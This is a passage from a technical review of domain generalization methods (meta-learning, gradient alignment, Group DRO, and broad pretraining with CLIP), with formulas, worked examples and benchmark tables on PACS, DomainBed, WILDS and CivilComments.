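To compute L_global, the algorithm averages the features of each class in each population, passes the averages through the classifier, and penalizes differences in the resulting probabilities between the meta-train and meta-test populations. For example, a network that mistakes cartoon dogs for horses more often than for houses should do the same with sketches of dogs. L_local pulls records of the same class together, whichever population they come from, and pushes different classes apart. Like class-conditional matching, both losses assume that cases within a class are alike in every population.

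On PACS with AlexNet, MASF averaged 75.2% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for pooled training. This 3.5-point gain shrank to 1.8 and 1.5 points with two deeper networks. On VLCS, MASF gained 1.9 points. Dou and colleagues' own version of MLDG gained an average of 0.8 points over pooled training on PACS but lost 1.2 on sketches, which had supplied more than half of MLDG's gain in the original experiments. Their pooled baseline was also higher than the original MLDG score of 70.0%.

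A test on brain scans from four clinical centres is closer to generalizing across human populations. The task was to outline three types of tissue, scored by Dice, which measures overlap with the correct outline. MASF beat pooled training at every held-out centre, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The choice of source data could make a much larger difference than that. At one held-out centre, networks trained on a single other centre scored 73.5%, 76.3% or 88.4%, depending on the training centre, while pooled training scored 88.6% and MASF 89.5%.

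### More practice from the same populations

*Episodic Training for Domain Generalization* (2019) simulates an unfamiliar population without a trial step. It trains a separate feature extractor Φⱼ for each source population and requires a shared classifier ψ to cope with the wrong one:

minimize over ψ: E[ℓ(ψ(Φⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)], with i ≠ j

For example, records from Ghana pass through a fixed feature extractor trained only on records from Guatemala, and the shared classifier must still label them correctly. A similar rule pairs the shared feature extractor with classifiers trained on other populations. Neither rule requires second derivatives. Dou and colleagues list scores of 72.0% on PACS and 72.9% on VLCS for this method, less than a point above their own pooled baselines, so the advantage is uncertain.

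Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*, put the source populations in random order and apply MLDG's simulated test at each point in the sequence. For three populations, the objective is:

L₁(θ) + βL₂(θ − αL₁′) + βL₃(θ − α(L₁′ + L₂′))

N populations have N! orderings but only N ways to hold out one, so with six countries, sequential training would have 720 exercises instead of six. The Taylor expansion suggests that the figure of 720 overstates the variety. To first order, and with β = 1, the sequential objective is the sum of the losses minus α times the dot products of all pairs of gradients, whatever the order of the populations. MLDG's random divisions also cover every pair over time, so with six countries both methods work with the same 15 pairs. Any advantage of sequential training must come from covering all the pairs at every step, or from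 smaller terms that the expansion leaves out.

### Fish

Sequential training also has a fast version that uses only first derivatives. Shi and colleagues published nearly the same algorithm in 2021 under the name Fish. Both adapt Reptile, a few-shot method that Nichol and colleagues introduced. Fish repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current weights θ.
2. Take one ordinary gradient step with the copy on a batch from each source population in turn, in random order.
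3. Move θ part of the way towards the copy's final position.

To see why this aligns gradients, take two populations with losses A and B. The first step moves the copy by −αA′. The second step uses the gradient of B at the new position, which is roughly B′ − αB″A′. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total movement is:

−α[A′ + B′ − (α/2)(B″A′ + A″B′)]

The expression B″A′ + A″B′ is the gradient of the dot product A′·B′. Fish therefore approximately minimizes A + B − (α/2)A′·B′, which has the same form as MLDG's objective. Like MLDG's first-order shortcut, Fish includes the effect of the second derivatives without computing them. On a synthetic task, Fish was about ten times as fast as maximizing the dot product directly.

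Shi and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes exact in direction as α approaches zero. But the weight of the alignment term is proportional to α, so the approximation is most accurate when the term has the least effect. They also derive a version that sets this weight separately and find that changing it makes little difference, which leaves some doubt about whether alignment explains Fish's results. In the earlier example with two weights, Fish settles at w₂ = 0.65, so it favours the population with the steeper loss, as MLDG does.

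Fish has had more realistic tests than most of these methods. Shi and colleagues tested it on WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the shifts arose naturally, and followed the WILDS rules for choosing settings. The pooled figures below come from WILDS.

| Task | Populations | Measure | Pooled training | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth from satellite images | 23 countries | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.80 |
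| Tumours in tissue slides | 5 hospitals | Accuracy | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| Land use from satellite images | 16 years in 5 regions | Worst-region accuracy | 32.8% | 34.6% |
| Toxic online comments | 8 demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 72.8% |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 324 locations | F1 score | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| Product reviews | 7,676 reviewers | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8% | 53.3% |

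Fish's gains across countries and hospitals are smaller than the spread of the pooled results, which is 0.03 for countries and 6.4 points for hospitals. Its large gain on comments is not domain generalization, because the training data include all eight groups. The basic form of Fish takes one step per population, which gives small groups more weight than pooling does, and simple reweighting reached 66.2% on the comments. Fish did badly on the camera traps, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the large number of populations. On seven image collections in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, Fish averaged 67.1% and pooled training 67.0%, with settings chosen on source data.

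Wang and colleagues (2025) show that any weighted combination of the copy's steps matches gradients to first order, so Fish's equal weights are only one option. Because later steps partly overwrite earlier ones, their method, Arith, gives the n steps weights proportional to n, n − 1, …, 1, which amounts to averaging the positions the copy passes through. On five DomainBed collections, Arith averaged 65.0%, compared with 63.9% for Fish, 63.6% for MLDG and 63.3% for pooled training. On PACS, it scored 86.5% with one population per step and 85.9% with the populations mixed, so some of its advantage may come from averaging alone. They also found that the Adam optimizer undermines Fish, because its momentum blends each population's gradient with those of earlier populations.

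*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes other methods that compare gradients differently. AND-mask sets a component of the gradient to zero if most other populations don't share its sign. Fishr matches how much gradients vary from record to record across populations. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, AND-mask scored 62.0% and Fishr scored 64.0%.

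### Matching gradients and Hessians

Two losses with the same gradient at one point can still separate quickly if they curve differently. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, therefore match Hessians as well as gradients. They prove a bound on the loss in the target that becomes tighter as the derivatives of the source losses become more alike. Their algorithm, CMA, minimizes:

(1/M) Σᵢ [Rᵢ + a‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² + b‖Hᵢ − H̄‖²]

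Here gᵢ and Hᵢ are the gradient and Hessian of population i's loss, and ḡ and H̄ are their averages over the M populations. CMA computes them only for the network's last layer, where exact formulas exist.

The theory connects methods that had seemed unrelated. IRMv1 penalizes nonzero gradients, and Fish aligns gradients. CORAL matches feature covariances, which approximately matches Hessians because the Hessian of the last layer depends on products of pairs of features. But matching derivatives does not resolve a conflict between populations. In the example with two weights, a large gradient penalty would push the model to w₂ = 1.67, where the gradients are equal, but this is further from either population's best value than a compromise needs to be.

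On five DomainBed collections, CMA averaged 71.5% accuracy, Fishr 71.2% and pooled training 69.2%. Two thirds of CMA's gain over pooled training came from Colored MNIST, and on the other four collections the gain averaged about 1 point. Chen and colleagues chose the settings using data from the test domain (oracle model selection). They present the results as support for the theory and do not claim that CMA outperforms existing methods.

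### Shifts in label frequencies and features together

Methods that align features usually assume that each class is equally common everywhere. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, drop this assumption. They bound the risk in a held-out population by:

R_source + Σ_c |π_new(c) − π_source(c)| · R_source(c) + K Σ_c π_new(c) · W(c)

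Here π(c) is the frequency of class c, R_source(c) is the error rate on that class in the source data, W(c) is the distance between the features of class c in the two places, and K is a constant. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misclassifies 30% of anaemic children and 10% of healthy ones, and that 20% of children are anaemic in the source country and 60% in the new one. The source error is 14% and the second term adds 16 points, so the bound is 30%. If the features don't change, the true error in the new country is 22%.

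The method, RC-ALIGN, adds an alignment loss A, which is low when a record's features lie closer to the centre of its own class in other populations than to the centres of other classes. The update is:

θ′ = θ − α(F′ + λA′)
θ ← θ − γG′(θ′)

Training also uses manifold mixup, which blends the internal features of pairs of images. RC-ALIGN relies on the ordinary classification loss, which pooled training also minimizes, to limit the effect of label frequencies.

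The theoretical case for the alignment loss is weak. Yeom and colleagues prove that the feature distance is at most A plus a measure of scatter plus the diameter of the feature space. But no distance can exceed the diameter of the space, so this inequality would hold even if A had nothing to do with the shift. Their empirical evidence is better. On VLCS, the alignment loss in the held-out domain correlated with the gap between target and source error over the course of training, with a coefficient of 0.69.

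RC-ALIGN averaged 73.0% on four DomainBed collections, compared with 68.9% for pooled training, 69.0% for MetaReg and 69.2% for MLDG. Yeom and colleagues chose its settings on source data, so this is a stronger result than CMA's. However, SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training and uses no meta-learning, reached 72.0%. The MASF and RC-ALIGN papers both include experiments that separate the contribution of meta-learning from that of the feature losses.

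| Average accuracy | MASF on PACS | RC-ALIGN on VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Meta-learning alone (MLDG) | 72.5% | 77.2% |
| Feature losses alone | 73.9% | 79.6% |
| Both | 75.2% | 80.2% |

In both MASF and RC-ALIGN, the feature losses improved results more than the simulated change of population did. Adding the simulation to the feature losses gained 1.3 points in MASF and 0.6 in RC-ALIGN. Manifold mixup brought RC-ALIGN to 81.0%.

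Yeom and colleagues also tested RC-ALIGN on five collections in which some classes are rare and class frequencies differ between domains. Its average accuracy was 1.3 to 8.6 points higher than that of pooled training and 0.9 to 2.1 points higher than that of the best earlier method. These tests may be easier than true domain generalization. Pooled training scored 97.1% on the imbalanced version of PACS and 85.5% on the ordinary version, which suggests that the training data already included the test styles.

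### Pseudo-domains

Meta-learning has few comparisons to learn from when there are few source populations. Three populations provide three pairs of gradients to align, and two provide only one. With a single population, Fish reduces to ordinary training, because it takes one step and then moves the weights towards the result. Wang, Grigsby and Qi (2023) describe the same problem for *PGrad*, which also visits the populations in turn but then follows the main directions in which the weights moved. To address it, they split each population's data into several batches and treat each batch as a separate population, known as a pseudo-domain.

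Random batches from one population differ only by chance, so they can help a model ignore sampling noise but contain no information about how populations differ. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving Fish randomly mixed groups in place of real domains. On PACS, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.9%, below pooled training. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, it fell from 68.6% to 66.5%, the same as pooled training. Accuracy did not fall on VLCS, where real domains had not helped.

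Grouping similar records makes the groups differ more. In *Domain Generalization with Pseudo-Domain Label for Face Anti-Spoofing*, Kim and Lee (2021) worked on detecting people who try to fool a face recognition system by holding up a photo or video of someone else. Throughout training, they repeatedly sorted the training images into three clusters by the averages and variances of a network's internal features, which tend to reflect visual style. On four held-out datasets, the AUC ranged from 87.6% to 93.1%, 0.4 to 2.0 points below a similar meta-learning method that used the real dataset labels. The clusters were a fair substitute for labels, but the images came from three datasets, so the experiment does not show that clustering can make up for having only one.

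Splitting data into clusters of similar records mainly imitates covariate shift. Splitting one country's data by region might also reproduce differences in disease or clinical habits. No split can reproduce differences in something that is constant throughout the country, such as the official haemoglobin threshold for anaemia. Splits also limit the size of the differences. In the earlier malaria example, if the share of children with malaria ranges from 2% to 20% across regions, the risk of anaemia for a given record ranges from 21% to 28%, far below the 40% in a country where half of children have malaria.

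### When the target differs in a new way

All these methods share MLDG's assumption that the target differs from the sources much as the sources differ from one another. Two synthetic tasks show how much their performance depends on it. In the first, Shi and colleagues trained networks to tell squares from ovals. Each source domain had its own pair of colours, one for each shape, and the test images had colours assigned at random from the training set. A colour learned in one source doesn't help in another source or in the target, but shape works in all of them. With ten sources, Fish scored 100% and pooled training scored 50%, which is chance. Pooled training needed at least 40 sources to reach 95%.

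The second task is Colored MNIST, where colour can agree with the label in both source domains and usually contradict it in the target domain. With settings chosen on source data, Fish and MLDG each averaged 51.6% over the held-out domains, and pooled training averaged 52.0%. CMA's gain of 8 points on this task depended on using target data to choose the settings.

The theory behind CMA explicitly assumes that the target is a mixture of the source populations. Chen and colleagues argue that this generally holds, because a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But that result depends on choosing the Gaussians freely, and a developer has a fixed set of countries. If malaria affects at most 15% of children in each of six countries, it affects at most 15% in any mixture of them. Chen and colleagues do list the requirement as a limitation. Yeom and colleagues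 allow the target to lie outside the mixtures by adding a term to their bound for its distance from them, but a developer cannot determine that distance from source data.

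## Training for the worst-served population

In the earlier example with two weights, pooled training achieves the lowest possible average loss, 0.80, but the loss is 0.32 in one population and 1.28 in the other, four times as high. Worst-group training minimizes the larger loss instead. This moves w₂ from 0.60 to 0.33, where both losses are 0.89, so the worst case improves by much more than the average worsens. A developer who doesn't know which source population the next population will resemble may reasonably prefer this.

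### Group DRO

The standard method is group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked out how to use it with large neural networks. If R_g is the model's risk in group g, the objective is:

minimize over θ: max over g of R_g(θ)

The worst group can change from one training step to the next, and jumping between groups makes training unstable. The algorithm therefore gives each group a weight q_g, with weights that add up to 1, and solves an equivalent problem:

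minimize over θ, maximize over q: Σ_g q_g R_g(θ)

After measuring each group's loss L_g on a batch of records, it updates the weights with a step size η:

q_g ← q_g · exp(ηL_g) / Σₖ qₖ · exp(ηLₖ)

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, each starts with a weight of 0.5, and the step size is 1. Multiplying the weights by e^0.2 and e^0.8 gives 0.61 and 1.11, and dividing by their sum gives 0.35 and 0.65. The next gradient step on the model gives the second group almost twice as much weight as the first. If the losses never changed, the second group would have 95% of the weight after five steps. Normally the second group's loss falls as the model improves, so the weights shift more slowly.

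At each step, Sagawa and colleagues draw one group at random, update only that group's weight, and then rescale the weights. This adds less than 5% to the training time. Training requires a group label for every record, but the finished model does not need one for new records.

### Why large networks need regularization

Large networks can memorize their training data. When they do, every group's training loss is close to zero, so a model that minimizes the average loss also minimizes the worst-served group's loss. The network fails only on new records from small groups, because it memorized their few training examples and learned little that carries over.

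Sagawa and colleagues showed this on three tasks. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on a land background. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and pairs containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group of test examples, first for networks trained until they fit the data almost perfectly and then for networks whose training stopped early.

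| Worst-group accuracy | Pooled, full training | Group DRO, full training | Pooled, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, Group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. Early stopping leaves some training errors, and the objective determines which groups they fall on. Pooled training concentrates these errors in small groups, so early stopping lowered its worst-group accuracy further on the two image tasks. A penalty on large weights, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, had an effect similar to early stopping on the image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI.

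Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of records in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Sampling all groups at the same rate achieves much of the gain on the image tasks. After a wider search for good settings, equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, it reached 64.8%, below pooled training's 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Small groups are not always the hardest, so a fixed correction for size can give weight to the wrong group. In the example with two weights, counting the populations in a ratio of 1 to 2 would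 give the same answer as Group DRO, but a developer would have to solve the problem to find that ratio. Sagawa and colleagues show that for neural networks, there may be no fixed group weights that work.

### A new mix of known groups

If a new population is a mixture of the training groups in proportions q_g, the model's risk there is Σ q_g R_g, where R_g is its risk on group g. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the risk is at most the worst group's risk. This bound holds for any proportions, but it is not guaranteed for a population that is not a mixture of the training groups.

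Whether a population is a new mix of the training groups depends on how the developer defines those groups. In the earlier malaria example, among children with the same clinic record, 60% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected are anaemic. If the groups are countries where malaria is rare, a country where half the children have it is not a mix of them. If the groups are infected and uninfected children, that country is an equal mix of the two, and the guarantee covers it as long as each group is otherwise like its counterpart in the training data.

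The guarantee can be weak, however. The record does not show who is infected, so the model has to give all these children the same risk. If the loss is the squared error of the predicted probability, predicting 50% minimizes the worst-group loss. The loss is then 0.25 for both groups, and therefore in every country, but predicting 50% for all children, whatever their record, would give the same loss. A model trained on pooled data from a country where 10% of children have malaria predicts 24%, with a loss of 0.18 in that country and 0.27 in one where half the children are infected. Worst-group training thus raises the loss by 0.07 in the first country and lowers it by 0.02 in the second.

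Changes within a group also fall outside the guarantee. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species in the smallest Waterbirds group between training and testing. Worst-group accuracy dropped noticeably for most existing methods, and by about 35% for one. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reports that established methods now perform about equally well when only the mix of groups changes, so it uses harder tests, such as training on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men with glasses. There is little sign of a benefit for entirely new domains, since Group DRO scored below pooled training on all nine such datasets in *WILDS* (2020).

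Unlabelled records from the new population can replace some of these assumptions. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) take the inputs from the target population, allowing for small errors because a small sample may be unrepresentative. They train for the worst case over mixtures of the relations P(Y|X) estimated from the sources. They report clear gains over earlier methods, especially when target records are scarce. The target's P(Y|X) still has to be close to such a mixture.

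### CivilComments

The best-known test on demographic groups is CivilComments, the 450,000 online comments on which Shi and colleagues tested Fish. A classifier must label each comment as toxic or not. Classifiers often learn to associate mentions of certain groups with toxicity, so they flag harmless comments about those groups. The version in *WILDS* measures accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), which gives 16 overlapping groups.

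| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal sampling of toxic and non-toxic comments | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO on the same two groups | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Equal sampling of four groups, by toxicity and mention of Black identity | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO on the same four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Group DRO improved performance on the worst group by 14 points, but balancing toxic and non-toxic comments improved it by 13 points without using any information about identity, so most of the problem was that toxic comments are rare. Using all 512 combinations of toxicity and the eight identities as groups made little further difference.

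Large gaps between identities remained. The model trained with Group DRO on two groups wrongly flagged 28% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black identity and 7% of those that mention Christians. Adding Black identity to the groups slightly improved accuracy on the former but reduced it for some others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a CivilComments classifier was also least accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black identity, at 44.0%.

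CivilComments groups comments by whom they mention, not by who wrote them, so its results don't show whether a classifier treats Black writers fairly. It also tests performance on a changed mix of known groups, not on a new population.

The choice of pretrained model may matter more than the training objective. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was about a third to a half smaller for two other language models than for the WILDS model with robust training. The two models had also learned from other toxicity data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

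### Groups whose loss stays high

Group DRO gives weight to any group with a high loss, whatever the cause, but more training on a group cannot help if the cause is wrong labels. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) demonstrated this with three synthetic groups that share the same true rule. When 20% of the training labels in one group were flipped, Group DRO ended up training on that group alone, and its worst-group test loss was 0.35. The paper's method reached 0.25 by favouring the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups, which is similar to the gradient alignment in MLDG and Fish.

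The same problem can arise with correct labels if one group is harder to predict. In the malaria example, even predicting each group's true risk gives a loss of 0.24 for infected children and 0.16 for uninfected ones. Because of this difference, the worst-group prediction is 50% rather than 40%, the midpoint between the two groups' true risks.

In speech recognition, the loss may not be comparable between groups. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained recognizers on sets of six languages, using a common loss function that tends to be higher for longer recordings. Group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, although it was among the languages the model recognized best. Compared with ordinary training, Group DRO increased the error rate of the worst language in seven of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14.

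Bartelds and colleagues compare languages on batches of about equal total duration and divide L_g by q_g + α in the weight update, so a group that already has a large weight gains less. With losses fixed at 0.2 and 0.8, ordinary Group DRO would eventually put all the weight on the second group. With α = 0.1 and small steps, the weights settle at 0.14 and 0.86. The new method had a lower worst-language error rate than both alternatives in every setting, by up to 47% compared with ordinary training, and the lowest average error rate in 13 of 14. This is good evidence that worst-group training can work across languages, but only if the losses are comparable.

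### Missing group labels

Many datasets don't record the relevant groups. HAM10000, for example, doesn't record skin tone. One response is to guess the groups from a model's mistakes. JTT trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Many of these examples come from neglected groups when the labels are clean, but *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that when some labels were wrong, JTT mainly gave weight to the mislabelled examples. Its method considers only groups that a simple rule can describe, since no simple rule picks out random errors.

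Methods that train without group labels often still need them to choose settings. *ProME* (2026) lists several, including JTT, that use a validation set with group labels for this. Labelling a small validation set takes less work than labelling all the training data, but someone still has to decide in advance which groups matter.

### The cost to everyone else

In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 79 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The trade-off was less favourable in a synthetic task in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), where Group DRO corrected about half of the errors on small groups but reduced accuracy on the large ones. A developer can also minimize a weighted sum of the average loss and the worst-group loss. Choosing the weights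 requires a value judgment about how much a loss for one group matters compared with a gain for another.

### Preferences of different groups

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), DPO brought models closer to the survey answers of every demographic group tested, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened. In *MixDPO* (2026), results were also weaker than average for education groups with few members in the data.

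Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply Group DRO to this kind of training. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, their objective is:

minimize over π: max over g of E_g[−log σ(βh)]
h = log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

Here π is the model, π₀ is the model before this training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The prompt also names the group, so the model can give different answers to different groups.

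Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of their method with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most common answer as the preferred one, which leaves out everyone there who disagrees. Compared with the same training without group weights, the method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. They note that it offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. All five countries were in the training data, so the experiment does not show how the model would answer for a country left out of training.

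## Relying on broad data and large-scale pretraining

Invariance methods, meta-learning and worst-group training all change how a model learns from a given set of source populations. A developer could instead add more populations to the training data. On this view, if the training data are varied enough, few populations will be unlike those the model was trained on, and the breadth of the data matters more than the training objective. The bound by Blanchard and colleagues partly supports this view, since one of its terms shrinks only as the number of populations grows.

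Most of the evidence concerns models trained on images and captions from the web. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between the image and other captions. To classify images with CLIP, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption closest to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no further training. CLIP did well on drawings and paintings, which earlier networks trained on photographs had classified badly.

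### Augmentation and weight averaging

A developer who can't collect data from more populations can alter the existing records, which is known as augmentation. One form, mixup, blends two records and their labels:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′
ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)y′

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the two records come from different populations, the result resembles a record from a population between them. For images, a developer can also redraw a photograph in another style or generate new pictures. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose 512 visual styles, such as pixel art, and an image generator produce eight pictures in each. They used the pictures to train CLIP's classifier to ignore style.

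Augmentation works only if the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. Random changes of colour can help a model recognize dogs in photos from an unfamiliar camera, but they would hide the paleness of the eyelids that indicates anaemia. Mixing, like MLDG's simulated changes of population, can't produce variation far beyond that in the source data.

In weight averaging, the developer trains a network as usual, without changing the data, and deploys the average of its weights over many training steps. The weights move around within a region of low loss during training, and their average tends to lie nearer the middle of that region than the final weights do. The aim is to find a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Suppose the source loss rises by ½cd² at a distance d from its minimum, where c is the curvature, and the new population's loss has the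 same shape but a minimum 0.2 away. Using the source solution on the new population adds 0.2 to the loss if c is 10, but only 0.02 if c is 1. Averaging therefore helps when the best weights for the new population are close to those for the sources. It can't help much with a feature whose relation to the label reverses in the new population.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, meaning that they continue training it on their own labelled data. This can damage it. The source loss gives no reason to preserve a feature that is useful only in other populations, so training may overwrite it. The simplest protection is a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights θ₀:

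minimize over θ: F(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

F is the loss on the source data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other methods work on the model's features or outputs. MIRO keeps the internal features informative about those of the pretrained model. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and uses CLIP's text encoder to guide the outputs. LP-FT trains only a new classifier on the frozen network before fine-tuning the whole network, because starting with a random classifier would cause large and needless changes to the features.

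Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, compared these methods on five DomainBed collections, starting from an open version of CLIP. Without fine-tuning, the model averaged 71.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on the pooled source data lowered this to 65.5%. LP-FT reached 66.3%, a form of weight averaging called MPA 73.6%, MIRO 75.0% and CLIPood 78.1%. Preserving what the model had already learned evidently mattered more than anything pooled training added. But these results don't show whether the pretrained model can handle new domains or had already trained on them.

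### CLIP without drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by removing drawings from CLIP's training data, starting from LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. An earlier study had deleted near-copies of the test images from LAION and found that CLIP still did well. That didn't rule out contamination, because a network can learn how sketches look from sketches that are not in the test, and at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, a category that includes drawings, paintings and other graphics.

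The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They set the classifiers so that 98% of the images assigned to a domain belonged there, which meant discarding many usable images. This left 57 million natural images. They then trained CLIP from scratch on this set and on other sets of the same size, and cleaned the test sets in the same way.

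| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images was slightly higher than with the random sample. The loss therefore can't come from generally worse data. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would have closed the gap.

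The network still learned something about drawings from photographs, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP generalizes to new styles, but much less than researchers had assumed.

Son and colleagues tried a method that takes less compute than retraining from scratch. They trained an existing CLIP model to unlearn the styles in DomainNet, a collection of photographs and several kinds of drawing. Accuracy on sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%. The procedure therefore removed more than the intended styles, so its results are less clean evidence than those from retraining.

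### Splitting the test data by alignment

Teterwak and colleagues left the pretraining data alone and divided the test images instead. They first measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data, but this predicted accuracy only weakly. A better predictor was alignment, the cosine similarity between an image and the correct label before any fine-tuning:

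alignment = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is CLIP's vector for the image and v is its vector for a caption naming the correct class. After fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from almost zero for the least aligned images to nearly perfect for the most aligned.

The researchers discarded images with alignment below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because they often contained the written class name. They split the rest at 0.21.

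| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Pooled training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MPA | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Oracle (trained on target data too) | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Teterwak and colleagues infer that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining and learn few new features that generalize. The table only partly supports this. They chose the threshold of 0.21 because accuracy began to climb there, so that choice itself produces some of the difference between the columns. Poorly aligned images are also harder, often because the object is small and surrounded by other things, and even the oracle scores 15 points lower on them. CLIPood beats pooled training by 14 points on well-aligned images and still by 10 on poorly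 aligned ones.

The gap to the oracle is more informative. CLIPood is 6 points behind the oracle on well-aligned images and 19 points behind on poorly aligned ones. About two thirds of the larger gap comes from one collection, TerraIncognita, whose domains are the locations of wildlife cameras. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the oracle 83.2%. A network can clearly learn to recognize the animals from these cameras' images, but CLIPood did not learn to do so from web pretraining and data from other locations. A model moved between clinics could fail in the same way, because clinics also differ in ways that web images may not cover.

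Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The further a dataset was from ImageNet, the less fine-tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.76. They measured distance by combining how unusual the images look with how unfamiliar the class names are. The correlation was −0.61 for class names alone and only −0.10 for images alone, so new kinds of objects seem to have been a bigger problem than new kinds of pictures.

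### Varying the mixture of domains

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP can handle styles outside its training data by checking whether adding clipart and paintings to that data helps it with sketches. They trained CLIP models on mixtures of comparable size and always tested them on sketches of the same classes.

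| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of competing classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on a variety of other styles closed somewhat less than half of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the tested classes. This is real generalization, and the best evidence here that the benefit of broad data doesn't come only from covering the target domain.

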